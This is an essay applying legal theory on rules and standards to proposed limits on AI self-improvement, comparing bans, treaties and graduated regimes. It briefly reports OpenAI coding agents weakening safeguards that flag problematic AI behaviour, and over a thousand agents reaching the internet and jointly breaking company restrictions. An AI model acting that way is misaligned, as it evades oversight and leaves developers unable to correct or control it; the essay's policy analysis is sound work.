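# Rules versus standards in choosing limits on AI self-improvement

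## What rules and standards are, and what would be limited

Legal theorists divide legal commands into rules and standards. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, before anyone acts. With a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", a court or agency decides the content later, when it judges a particular case. Scholars have argued for decades about when each form works better, usually with traffic, pollution or accidents in mind.

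AI self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems, raises the same choice. The process is recursive when each generation helps to build the next. Governments could forbid AI systems from developing their successors, forbid it except in projects that an agency permits, or allow it under graduated limits, which are duties that grow with a system's capability, autonomy or risk. Some of the pressure for limits comes from inside the industry. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose mandatory safety rules, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

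### When a law gets its content

A driver who does 65 on an empty, dry road at noon has broken a 55 mph limit, and she could have known it from her speedometer. If the law instead requires her to drive reasonably, she may have done nothing wrong, but nobody can be certain until an officer stops her and a court rules. Montana once had a law of this kind, which required daytime drivers to be "reasonable and prudent". Legal scholars class it as a standard, although it was called the "Basic Rule". *Catalogs* (Parchomovsky and Stein, 2015) explains that people under a rule can work out whether the law permits what they plan to do. A standard gives them less guidance, because a court or agency settles its precise meaning only after the fact.

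Lawyers often describe rules as simple and rigid, and standards as subtle and flexible. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguished two questions that this description mixes together, which are when a law gets its content and how much detail it contains. He defined the difference between a rule and a standard by timing alone. His encyclopedia entry *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) has an example from water pollution, where lawmakers can write a ban as either a rule or a standard. A rule would list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply. A standard would forbid releases of "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous.

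The difference between rules and standards is a matter of degree. Lawmakers who write the general ban can attach a partial list, or criteria for judging a substance, and each addition makes the law more like a rule. Kaplow argues that even the wording need not change, because what matters is how much people can know in advance. If everybody expects courts to rely on a recent government study of which substances are dangerous, the general ban works almost exactly as a list would. The same would presumably hold for AI. A statute against "unsafe" self-improvement would be worded as a standard, but if the regulator published a set of tests and always followed the results, the statute would work as a rule.

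Detail is a separate matter. It is tempting to think of a standard as the more discriminating instrument, since a judge who applies one may consider anything relevant. Kaplow's answer is that judges and litigants have limited time and money. In an ordinary negligence case with modest stakes, nobody commissions a stack of expert studies. A tax code, on the other hand, distinguishes far more situations than a jury would if someone simply asked it how much tax a person ought to pay. So a rule can be intricate and a standard crude. (Kaplow's own test for choosing between them is cost: rules usually cost more to write, standards more to interpret and apply.)

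His analysis mostly concerns laws enforced through penalties after people have acted. He notes that it needs changing where an official decides about future conduct, as in granting a licence. This matters for AI because an agency might review projects before they begin. Even if the agency applied an open-ended standard such as "adequate safeguards", each developer would have an answer before starting work. The usual complaint about standards, that people learn what the law required only when it is too late, would therefore apply much less. But developers would have to wait for a decision, and they would still have to guess what it would be when choosing which projects to prepare.

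### Rules that miss their purpose

Lawmakers who fix a law's content in advance have to decide about cases that nobody has yet seen. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes a rule as a generalisation with a purpose behind it. For example, lawmakers want only responsible people to drive, but responsibility is hard to measure, so they generalise about age and forbid driving under sixteen. This rule is over-inclusive, meaning that it forbids conduct its purpose gives no reason to forbid, because it keeps some careful fifteen-year-olds off the road. It is also under-inclusive, meaning that it permits conduct its purpose does give reason to forbid, because it lets reckless adults drive. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" policy has both problems, since read literally it excludes a well-behaved guide dog and admits a bear.

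Advisers and officials all work with generalisations, most of which fail in some cases. For Schauer, a generalisation becomes a rule only if officials follow it even in the cases where it fails, which he calls entrenchment. An official who treats the driving age as a rule of thumb will let a careful fifteen-year-old drive, because the purpose behind the age limit does not apply to her, but an official who treats it as a rule will refuse and count the limit itself as a reason.

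Schauer gives the example of a police officer. If the law empowers her to ticket drivers who exceed 55 miles per hour, and only those drivers, she decides how fast a car was going, but not which speed is unlawful or which speeding drivers to let off. If her instructions are to "ensure safe driving", she decides all three. Schauer places a third kind of official between these positions, one who judges each case on its merits but counts the value of having a rule among those merits. He regards the range as a continuum, with large, rigid categories at one end and narrow, easily reopened ones at the other.

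A rule that gives the wrong result in this way need not be a bad rule. DeCew, reviewing Schauer's book *Playing by the Rules*, explains that in Schauer's view over- and under-inclusive rules are not defective. A counterexample is a reason to consider revising the rule, but the better choice may well be to keep it. Nearly every country keeps its minimum driving age, knowing that some younger people would drive well.

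Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when the law gets its content, and Schauer adds the question of whether that content binds officials who would prefer a different result. For example, a legislature could publish an exact numerical limit, and an agency could then waive it whenever it seemed pointless. Developers could not rely on the limit even though it was set in advance, and the law would have become more like a standard without any change in its text.

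Neither scholar was writing about AI, so applying their work to it is inference. Suppose a limit is meant to stop people losing control of AI systems built by other AI systems. Nobody can measure directly whether a system will escape control, so a rule needs a measurable proxy, such as the amount of computing used in training. A rule that barred AI agents from changing the code of any large training run would stop an agent from correcting a typing error in a log message. It would also not cover a dangerous method that needed little computing. Schauer points out that even a rule that fits its purpose perfectly when it is drafted can fit badly in circumstances that nobody could then have imagined, a problem philosophers of law call "open texture". AI methods change within months, so such circumstances would probably arise soon.

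A rule that covers too much is easier to repair than one that covers too little. Schauer observes that admitting a guide dog despite a "no dogs" rule seems to involve less assertion of authority than stretching the rule to cover bears and pigs. An official who declines to apply a ban uses less power than one who extends it to conduct the legislature never named. Similarly, an AI regulator could quietly excuse a harmless project from an over-broad ban, but would have a harder time reaching a dangerous technique that a narrow ban had missed. Schauer warns against relying too heavily on this asymmetry. It assumes that wrongly using official power is worse than wrongly failing to use it, and someone who expects catastrophe from a missed case would not accept that.

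### Forbidding and specifying are separate choices

Whether to forbid an activity is a separate choice from whether to settle the law's content in advance. People who debate AI policy easily confuse the two, treating "rule" as "ban" and "standard" as "permission", because a flat prohibition sounds clear-cut and a graduated scheme sounds like a matter of judgement. Kaplow's two pollution laws both prohibit something, but only one specifies in advance what is prohibited. Together the two choices give four kinds of law. The examples in the table, including their numbers, are invented.

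| | Rule: content fixed in advance | Standard: content settled case by case |
|---|---|---|
| **Prohibition** | A crisp ban: "No AI system may start a training run that uses more than 10^25 computing operations." | A vague ban: "No one may carry out dangerous recursive self-improvement." |
| **Permission with conditions** | Crisp tiers: "A developer whose AI agents score above 30% on a named research test must report to the agency. Above 60%, a named employee must also approve every training run." | Case-by-case review: "A project may go ahead if the agency finds its safeguards adequate to the risk." |

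A developer could check its plans against the crisp ban as easily as against the crisp tiers. Both depend on a number, and both would be over- and under-inclusive around that number in the way Schauer describes. The vague ban depends on the word "dangerous", and until a court had interpreted that word, the developer would not know whether the ban might cover almost all automated research or almost none. In that respect, the vague ban is more like case-by-case review than the crisp ban, despite its stern wording.

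Someone who wants predictable law has a reason to prefer crisp commands, but crisp tiers would be as predictable as a crisp ban. Someone who distrusts officials' discretion can object to a vague ban for the same reason as to case-by-case review. Conversely, someone who believes that AI systems should never build their successors must still decide how to word the prohibition, and a bad choice could defeat its purpose.

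The line between prohibiting and permitting is not perfectly sharp either. A law that allowed self-improvement only after the developer had proved that the successor could never escape control would in effect be a ban if nobody knew how to prove this. A prohibition with a narrow enough definition would permit nearly everything that companies want to do. A ban with an approval route combines two entries in the table, a crisp prohibition for everyone and a standard for deciding who is exempt.

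### What AI systems already do in building AI

Any of these laws would have to apply to some activity. AI self-improvement consists of several activities, and AI systems have taken over some much more than others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published by its Anthropic Institute in June 2026, divides building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineers write code, set up computing infrastructure and oversee training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. Much of the evidence comes from work done inside Anthropic by its own Claude models.

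AI took on writing code first. From 2023, staff copied short snippets from chatbots into their text editors. Then coding agents, AI systems that can act directly on files and programs, began editing whole files. By mid-2026, agents ran code themselves and handed hours of work to other agents. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it counts lines and ignores their quality.

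Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, argues in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that more AI-written code is a sign of helpful technology and not of "a great leap". Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology accused the big companies of joining a "hype train". The objection has some force against counts of code, but less against tests in which agents ran the experiments and a fixed measure scored the result.

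Anthropic repeats one such test with every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and repeatedly rewrites, runs and times it, trying to make it as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so these results are no reason to expect a 52-fold speedup in real training runs, but they do allow a fair comparison between the models and with the human.

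OpenAI has measured how far its agents get with its researchers' own tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 18 November, contains estimates of how often agents finish a task without human intervention:

| Task | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Research tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| Research tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |
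| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August–October 2026) |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | – | 25% (August–October 2026) |

The rise since March may not be entirely due to better agents. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, as EconoTimes reports in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The gap between 79% and 25% is harder to dismiss, and is probably more useful to a lawmaker. It shows that "AI research" includes some jobs that agents mostly do alone and others that they still fail at three times in four. OpenAI also describes humans as "still central to AI development", as quoted in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

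Still, coding agents have become hard to give up. Asked a hypothetical survey question, the median OpenAI researcher would rather lose 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, than lose frontier coding agents, according to EconoTimes. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices. A ban that covered this everyday use would therefore be a large intervention, whatever its effect on safety.

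A further step is training a model. PostTrainBench, a public test, measures how well an AI system can improve an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) by training it further. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark, who also co-wrote the Anthropic report, reports top scores of 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, 23.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, and 44.7% in August 2026 for Locus, a research system from the company Intology that runs on Claude Opus 5. With more computing power, Locus produced models that collectively beat the official version of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that human engineers had tuned to follow instructions.

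Opus 5 scored 34.1% without Locus's surrounding software, so more than ten points of the result came from how Intology organised the model's work and required no new model. A limit that applied only to training more powerful models would miss this kind of improvement. But tuning a 1.7-billion-parameter model is far from building a frontier system, and a law against "AI systems that train AI systems" would treat the two alike unless it set a size threshold.

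AI research also includes designing experiments. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 in computing, and they designed every experiment themselves. But the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale production models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring scheme.

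Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement within research sessions. Its staff picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's step or the human's was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The selection favours the model because the human had room to improve in every case. In a separate set of 127 moments where the human's move was already strong, the models won only about 20%.

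The last step would be a system that designs and trains its own successor with no human help. Anthropic says AI has not reached this step. It says people still choose which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach, and that large gaps remain between Claude and skilled humans in making these choices. People also check the output, which has become a constraint because agents now produce code faster than Anthropic's staff can review it. A graduated limit that required human review of every change would add to that review work, so even a condition that sounds modest could slow the whole process considerably.

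Anthropic worries that at the last step, when models build their successors, the occasional misalignment of today's models, meaning behaviour at odds with what their developers intend, could compound until people lose control of them. But some of the danger appears much earlier. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Those agents had not built a successor, so a prohibition that began only at full autonomy would not have covered them. If the purpose is to keep AI systems under control, such a prohibition is under-inclusive.

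Even the term "recursive self-improvement" has no settled meaning. Anthropic reserves it for a system that can develop its own successor fully autonomously, which no system can yet do. EconoTimes, reporting on OpenAI's proposal that laboratories publish indicators of the process, uses it for AI helping to speed the development of later AI systems, which happens at both companies every working day. A statute that banned "recursive self-improvement" without defining it would be a vague ban. Depending on the meaning a court chose, it would forbid either nothing that now exists or most of what frontier developers do.

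## The case for a flat prohibition

People who want to ban AI self-improvement outright usually argue first that a system that builds its own successor might escape human control, and that nobody could undo this. That danger alone does not justify a flat ban, because a careful regulator could also refuse dangerous projects one at a time. The further argument is that developers and officials with the power to grant exceptions will be under pressure from money, rivals and deadlines, and will sometimes grant the wrong ones. Antonin Scalia, Joseph Raz and Frederick Schauer each gave a reason for limiting the discretion of people in such positions. Their examples were judges, soldiers and traffic police, so the applications to AI below are inferences unless attributed to a source.

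### Why bind the person who decides

In *The Rule of Law as a Law of Rules* (1989), Scalia, then a US Supreme Court justice, contrasted general rules with the justice of Louis IX of France, who is said to have sat under an oak tree and settled his subjects' disputes as he thought right. A court that weighs all the circumstances works rather like the king. Its decision settles only that case, and the next judge, facing slightly different facts, can rule either way. The Supreme Court hears too few cases to correct the differences, so people with similar cases get different results. Scalia compared them to children, who will accept a ban on television but not one that spares a sibling.

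Scalia also valued rules for their predictability, but the rest of his argument concerns their effect on the judge. When she bases a decision on a general rule, she commits herself as well as the lower courts, and gives up the freedom to follow her preference in the next case. The rule also makes it easier for her to rule for a hated defendant, because she can point to a principle that earlier cases laid down. Scalia admitted that every rule fits some cases badly, and he expected judges to go on weighing circumstances in some areas of law, though he asked them to avoid it where they could.

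Raz, a legal philosopher, explained how a rule can bind someone who disagrees with it. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) he distinguished ordinary reasons, which count for or against an action, from exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. In his example, Ann hears late one evening of a complicated investment that she must accept or refuse by midnight. She is tired and does not trust her judgement, so she refuses without having concluded that the investment is bad. Her tiredness is a reason not to act on her own opinion of the investment, rather than a reason against the investment itself.

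A binding rule works similarly. Someone who treats a speed limit as one consideration among many will break it whenever she is late enough. If she treats it as exclusionary, she can still think about being late, but she does not let it justify speeding. Raz allowed that the exclusion has limits, so a soldier should follow orders he thinks unwise, but not an order to commit an atrocity.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argued that people should defer in this way if following the authority would lead them to act better, by the reasons that already apply to them, than following their own judgement. He also distinguished clear mistakes from large ones. If someone adds up one fraction and twenty-nine whole numbers and gets a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though perhaps only slightly. A total could also be wrong by thousands without anyone knowing until they redid the sum.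 So people can look out for clear mistakes and still rely on the authority, but checking for large ones would mean doing all its work themselves.

Schauer's argument for rules in *Playing by the Rules* depends on how often people err. An official who may look behind a rule to its purpose can correct some of the cases in which the rule gives the wrong answer, but she will also see exceptions where there are none and make mistakes the rule would have prevented. Schauer concedes that a perfect decision-maker would do better without rules, but a fallible one does better with them if her wrong exceptions outnumber her right ones.

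Suppose a ban covers 1,000 projects, of which 900 are dangerous and 100 are harmless. One official must apply the ban as written, while another may make exceptions. The second official recognises 80 of the harmless projects, but she also mistakes 5% of the dangerous ones for harmless on a calm day and 15% under pressure.

| | Harmless projects refused | Dangerous projects allowed | Total errors |
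|---|---|---|---|
| Official who must apply the ban | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Official who may make exceptions, calm | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| Official who may make exceptions, under pressure | 20 | 135 | 155 |

The second official does better than the ban only if she misjudges fewer than about 9% of the dangerous projects. She can therefore judge most projects correctly and still make more mistakes than someone who applies the ban without looking at them.

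The result depends heavily on how well the ban fits its purpose. If 500 of the 1,000 projects were harmless, the ban would produce 500 errors, and the official would make only 175 even under pressure. So Schauer's argument supports a prohibition on AI self-improvement only if most of what it forbids really is dangerous. (The count also treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which nobody who fears a catastrophe would accept.)

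### Exceptions under pressure

A developer applying its own safety policy is in much the same position as Ann, with a competitor's next release instead of the midnight deadline. Its staff may sincerely conclude that their safeguards are good enough, but they also want to continue. Raz's analysis suggests that they should not act on that conclusion, even if they cannot find an error in it.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who want Congress to ban superintelligence, make a similar point about the companies' promises. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders's office dated 3 September 2026, they note that Meta promised to "stop development", and OpenAI to "halt further development", if their technology outgrew their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. According to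 the press release, none of them has taken meaningful steps to back up these commitments. The companies could reply, perhaps correctly, that the conditions for stopping have not been met, but the companies themselves decide whether they have.

Companies may also not know when they have lost control. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office cites an incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI reached the internet on their own and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. A company that had promised to stop if it lost control would have continued for those two weeks, unaware that it was breaking its promise.

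An official faces different pressures. The company seeking permission knows more about its system than she does, and her own government may be worried about falling behind China. A rule lets her say that the law forbids the project, so she doesn't have to defend to the company's experts her own opinion that its safeguards are inadequate. This is Scalia's point about courage, and it may well matter more for a junior regulator than for a judge with life tenure.

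Opponents of a ban can also use Raz's test. Under it, people should defer only to an authority that does better than they would, and frontier developers understand their systems far better than any legislature. The best answer is that even the developers do not know enough. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prefer to limit training according to what the trained system could do, but they say nobody can confidently predict that before training. If they are right, an examiner who judged projects one by one would lack the most important information.

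Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute write that a ban is not usually the best way to deal with a dangerous technology, and that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They make an exception for superintelligence because they think it could kill everyone, and they consider even a 10% chance of that unacceptable.

Raz's distinction between clear and large mistakes suggests how a strict ban could still contain exceptions. Anyone can see, without estimating the risk of the whole training run, that an AI agent does no harm by correcting a typo in a log message, so the law could exempt such corrections with little downside. It would be harder to exempt a developer who says "our safeguards make this run safe", because an official would have to reassess the entire danger to check this.

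### What the American and British bills would forbid

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. He and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. It has not become law.

The Act has a permanent part and a temporary part. The permanent part forbids anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. One definition covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US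 government. The bill also forbids any system with one of six "precursor" traits. One of these is the capacity to automate AI research, which is how the bill restricts self-improvement.

The temporary part would stop advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department has written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Companies would then have to submit plans to the department before development and get its final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would also monitor frontier systems and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he hoped for medical breakthroughs.

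A person who violated or tried to get around the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves the company. Reason, a libertarian magazine, points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

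Such penalties make the wording especially important, and the definition of superintelligence is vague. "Match or exceed" human performance over "a broad range" of tasks is close to what many people mean by artificial general intelligence, or AGI. According to Axios, OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. A prosecutor and OpenAI could therefore have disagreed in court about whether a product already on sale met the definition. This places the prohibition among the vague bans in the four-part grid of rules and standards, bans and permissions.

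A vague ban loses much of the support that Scalia's and Schauer's arguments offer. An official under pressure could not grant an exception, but she could find that a system's abilities were not broad enough to count as superintelligence. The same lobbying, rivalry and hope of medical progress could influence that finding. Scalia's judge is bound because she cannot change what her rule means in the next case. The ban's sponsors have forbidden exceptions but left the definition of superintelligence open, so officials could still exercise the discretion that the sponsors distrust.

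The rest of the Act is closer to a conditional permission. Once the pause ended, a company could build advanced AI that was not superintelligent and had none of the precursor traits, provided the department approved its release. Approval could follow rules or case-by-case review, depending on what the department wrote.

In November, Casar called for a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI). Reason reports that he posted "Ban RSI" on X a day after the evaluation group METR published an assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar said that a "skinny bill" against RSI should be a priority for the new Congress and might win some Republican support.

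Casar's slogan is stricter than his explanation. In the interview he said that self-improvement should not go "unabated" until people had better control of the situation, which suggests a temporary limit, and perhaps one that slows the process without stopping it. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, describes a similar proposal from Representative Ro Khanna to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. Asked how his ban would work, Casar pointed to the larger Act, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. For now, his proposal is a vague ban too. A short bill could still make the ban precise, since it would need to define only one activity.

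*Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports that the British non-profit ControlAI drafted a ban, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, and that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in Parliament. The bill would create criminal offences punishable by large fines or imprisonment, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. It has little chance of passing because it is a private member's bill, one that an individual MP introduces without the government's backing.

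Sobel told Parliament that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI, which he described as able to improve and copy itself, under human control. But the bill's definition is based on harm rather than self-improvement, covering systems that can seriously damage UK security because they can displace, circumvent or subvert human authorities. No developer could measure this before training a system, and courts might disagree about it afterwards. The bill also provides for monitoring and curbing precursors to superintelligence, and these provisions could apply to self-improvement earlier, but its central prohibition is as vague as the American one.

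### A red line that humans may cross

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a statement in Beijing in March 2024 that lists several red lines for AI. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. One red line is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human ...". This covers both exact copies and successors of similar or greater ability.

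People often cite this as a call for a ban, but it permits any self-improvement that humans approve and assist, so it belongs with the permissions in the grid. It also does not specify which humans must approve. If a company's own engineer can, then most of what Anthropic and OpenAI do today might comply, because people there still choose the problems and decide which results to trust. If only a public authority can, it describes a licensing system. The scientists also did not say what the person approving should look for, so the line is closest to case-by-case review, which Schauer warns against.

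It is stricter in one respect, because the scientists wrote that no system should be *able* to improve itself without approval. A system with that ability would cross the line even if it never used the ability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards could not fail, which is much harder than keeping a record of who approved what.

### A ban with numbers

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted is the most precise of these proposals. It would begin with the United States and China and aim to include every country, because a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months. Its limits on training depend on the number of computing operations that a training run uses:

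| Training run | Treatment |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 operations | Forbidden |
| More than 10^23 operations of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors approve |
| Less than 10^22 operations | Allowed without approval or monitoring |

The 10^23 limit replaces the higher one for further training. It covers every model that existed before the agreement, because many are already public and nobody could take them back.

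The limits are low enough that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about three times the permitted maximum to train. But a hobbyist would be unlikely to reach 10^22 operations by accident, because 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 altogether in 2025, would need around a week to do so. The same chips would need about two years to reach 10^24. Larger groups of chips would have to be in facilities that inspectors can monitor.

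Scher and colleagues defend this ban partly because it is crisp. They observe that treaties often use numerical caps because these prevent arguments about what a description means. In 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test any nuclear weapon underground with a yield above 150 kilotons. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build it. An inspector would have to count operations, but not judge what the system might do.

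The limits apply whether people or AI agents do the training, so they forbid a large successor system but allow small-scale self-improvement. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text). An agent tuning a model of 1.7 billion parameters, the size that Intology's Locus system worked on, would reach 10^22 operations only after about a trillion tokens, so most such experiments would need no permission.

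Better methods would also weaken the limits over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall a hundredfold, the difference between 10^22 and 10^24, in a little over four years. A run that needed no approval could then produce a system as capable as one at today's forbidden level.

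For this reason the draft also restricts research, but in much less exact language. The restrictions cover research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence, including training methods that would "significantly increase" the abilities of general-purpose systems or "dramatically reduce" the computing they need. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, is not restricted. A researcher with a promising idea for more efficient training could not tell from these words alone whether she was allowed to pursue it. A technical body would classify restricted research as either controlled or prohibited and answer questions about the boundary, so the standard could gradually become something like a set of rules.

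The research article matters more now than when the draft appeared in November 2025. Scher and colleagues thought then that existing AI systems were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much through everyday use. They warned that once AI could automate a substantial part of AI development, governments would need more intrusive controls, covering the running of models as well as their training. OpenAI's agents now finish many research tasks unaided. Under the draft, such agents could not train a large successor, but only the vaguer research article would restrict existing models from searching for better methods.

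The proposals fall into the grid as follows:

| Proposal | What it covers | Place in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, permanent part | Superintelligence and systems with precursor traits | Vague ban |
| The same Act, after the pause | Other advanced AI | Permission with conditions, which the new department would write |
| Casar's "skinny bill" | Recursive self-improvement, until control is better | Vague ban, probably temporary |
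| UK bill | Systems that can override human authorities | Vague ban |
| IDAIS-Beijing red line | Self-improvement without human approval | Case-by-case review, with no reviewer named |
| Scher and colleagues, large training runs | More than 10^24 operations, or 10^23 for further training | Crisp ban |
| Scher and colleagues, medium training runs | 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Mostly case-by-case review |
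| Scher and colleagues, research | Work that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence | Vague ban that a technical body can make more precise |

The argument for binding decision-makers requires a rule with fixed content, and only the limit on large training runs has that. Even this limit is not entirely flat, because the technical body could change the thresholds and authorise larger runs for purposes that its director considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars. But the United States and China could each veto such a decision, so a company seeking an exception would have to persuade two rival governments, each with a reason to suspect the other's developers. The two governments could still agree to relax the ban, but a single official under pressure could not easily give way.

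## The case for graduated limits

Some people who take the dangers of advanced AI seriously still oppose a ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously when they unveiled their bill. But he did not endorse the ban and said he wanted "a more measured approach", Roll Call reports. Three weeks earlier he had called for an enforceable and verifiable agreement between Trump and Xi, so he was not asking for weak limits. Casar has also heard from critics, some in the tech industry, who object to a mandatory pause in the United States without an international agreement.

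The argument for graduated limits is that lawmakers want people to stay in control of AI systems but cannot say which research will threaten that control or which safeguards will protect it. A ban forces them to decide now what is too dangerous. Under graduated limits, they could require developers to keep control, demand stronger safeguards as systems become more capable, and write detailed rules once someone knows what they should contain.

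### Aiming a law at its purpose

A speed limit serves safety indirectly, through a number. Kennedy (1976), in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, explained that a standard refers directly to one of the law's objectives, such as fairness, good faith or due care. A judge who applies a standard has to establish the facts and then assess them against that objective.

Age limits misjudge some people, as Schauer's driving example showed. In Kennedy's view, such a rule requires officials to reach arbitrary results, though he accepted that this could still be better than letting them decide case by case who is mature enough.

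Rules also help people who want to do as much harm as the law allows. A "bad man", in the legal phrase Kennedy borrows, can find out exactly what the law forbids and do anything short of that. If fraud law listed every fact a seller must disclose, a dishonest seller could hide something not on the list. Under a general standard, he cannot be sure what a judge will count as fraud, so he has a reason to be open.

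The same argument applies to AI, though Kennedy was writing about private law. If the law limited training to 10^24 operations, a developer could legally train a model just under the limit and then build a more capable system by improving the software around the model, as Intology did with Locus. A duty to keep every successor under human control would cover the improved system, whichever method the developer used.

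Kennedy gives three standard replies in favour of rules. The first is that vague laws deter good conduct as well as bad, so a developer might drop useful safety research because it couldn't tell whether the research was lawful. The second is that an uncertain threat often fails to deter anyone. A mild punishment that is almost certain may work better than a severe one that is unlikely, which is a problem for any vague AI law with long prison terms. The third is that potential victims know to protect themselves when rules are clear. For example, buyers who know that a seller owes them nothing will inspect the goods. This reply is weak in the case of AI, because the public cannot inspect training runs inside a company.

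Standards need not stay vague. Each time a court applies one, it may create a small rule for similar facts. Over time these rules cover more cases, and the standard still covers those that nobody has considered. But Kennedy also warns that a large number of narrow rules can make the law less certain. If the law sets different ages for voting, drinking, driving and signing contracts, people will argue about which age applies in borderline cases. Graduated limits could have this problem. A developer whose system was in a low tier for autonomy and a high tier for capability would have good reason to argue about which tier governed a project.

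Sunstein (1995), in *Problems with Rules*, looked for ways to avoid a choice between rigid rules and no rules. He suggested a presumption in favour of privately adaptable rules, which give people entitlements but do not dictate outcomes. With tradable pollution permits, for example, the government fixes the total amount of pollution and factories decide who pollutes by trading permits. For AI, a government could give each developer a quota of computing power for research by AI agents and let the developer choose the projects. The quota would slow self-improvement without requiring officials to judge individual projects, but a developer could use all of it on the most dangerous project.

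Sunstein also wanted officials and citizens to be able to relax rules where they are too rigid, and he favoured judging the strengths and weaknesses of rules in each context. An AI regulator with this power could excuse harmless projects, but it could also give way to a powerful company, which is the danger Scalia and Schauer raise in arguing for binding officials.

### The trust that principles need

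Financial regulators have tried to govern a fast-changing industry through broad standards, which they call principles. The best-known example is the UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which among other things required firms to treat their customers fairly. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) explains that this approach lets firms find new ways to comply and spares regulators from rewriting their rules whenever the market changes. It adds that customers benefit if firms concentrate on the result and not on "creative compliance", obeying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose.

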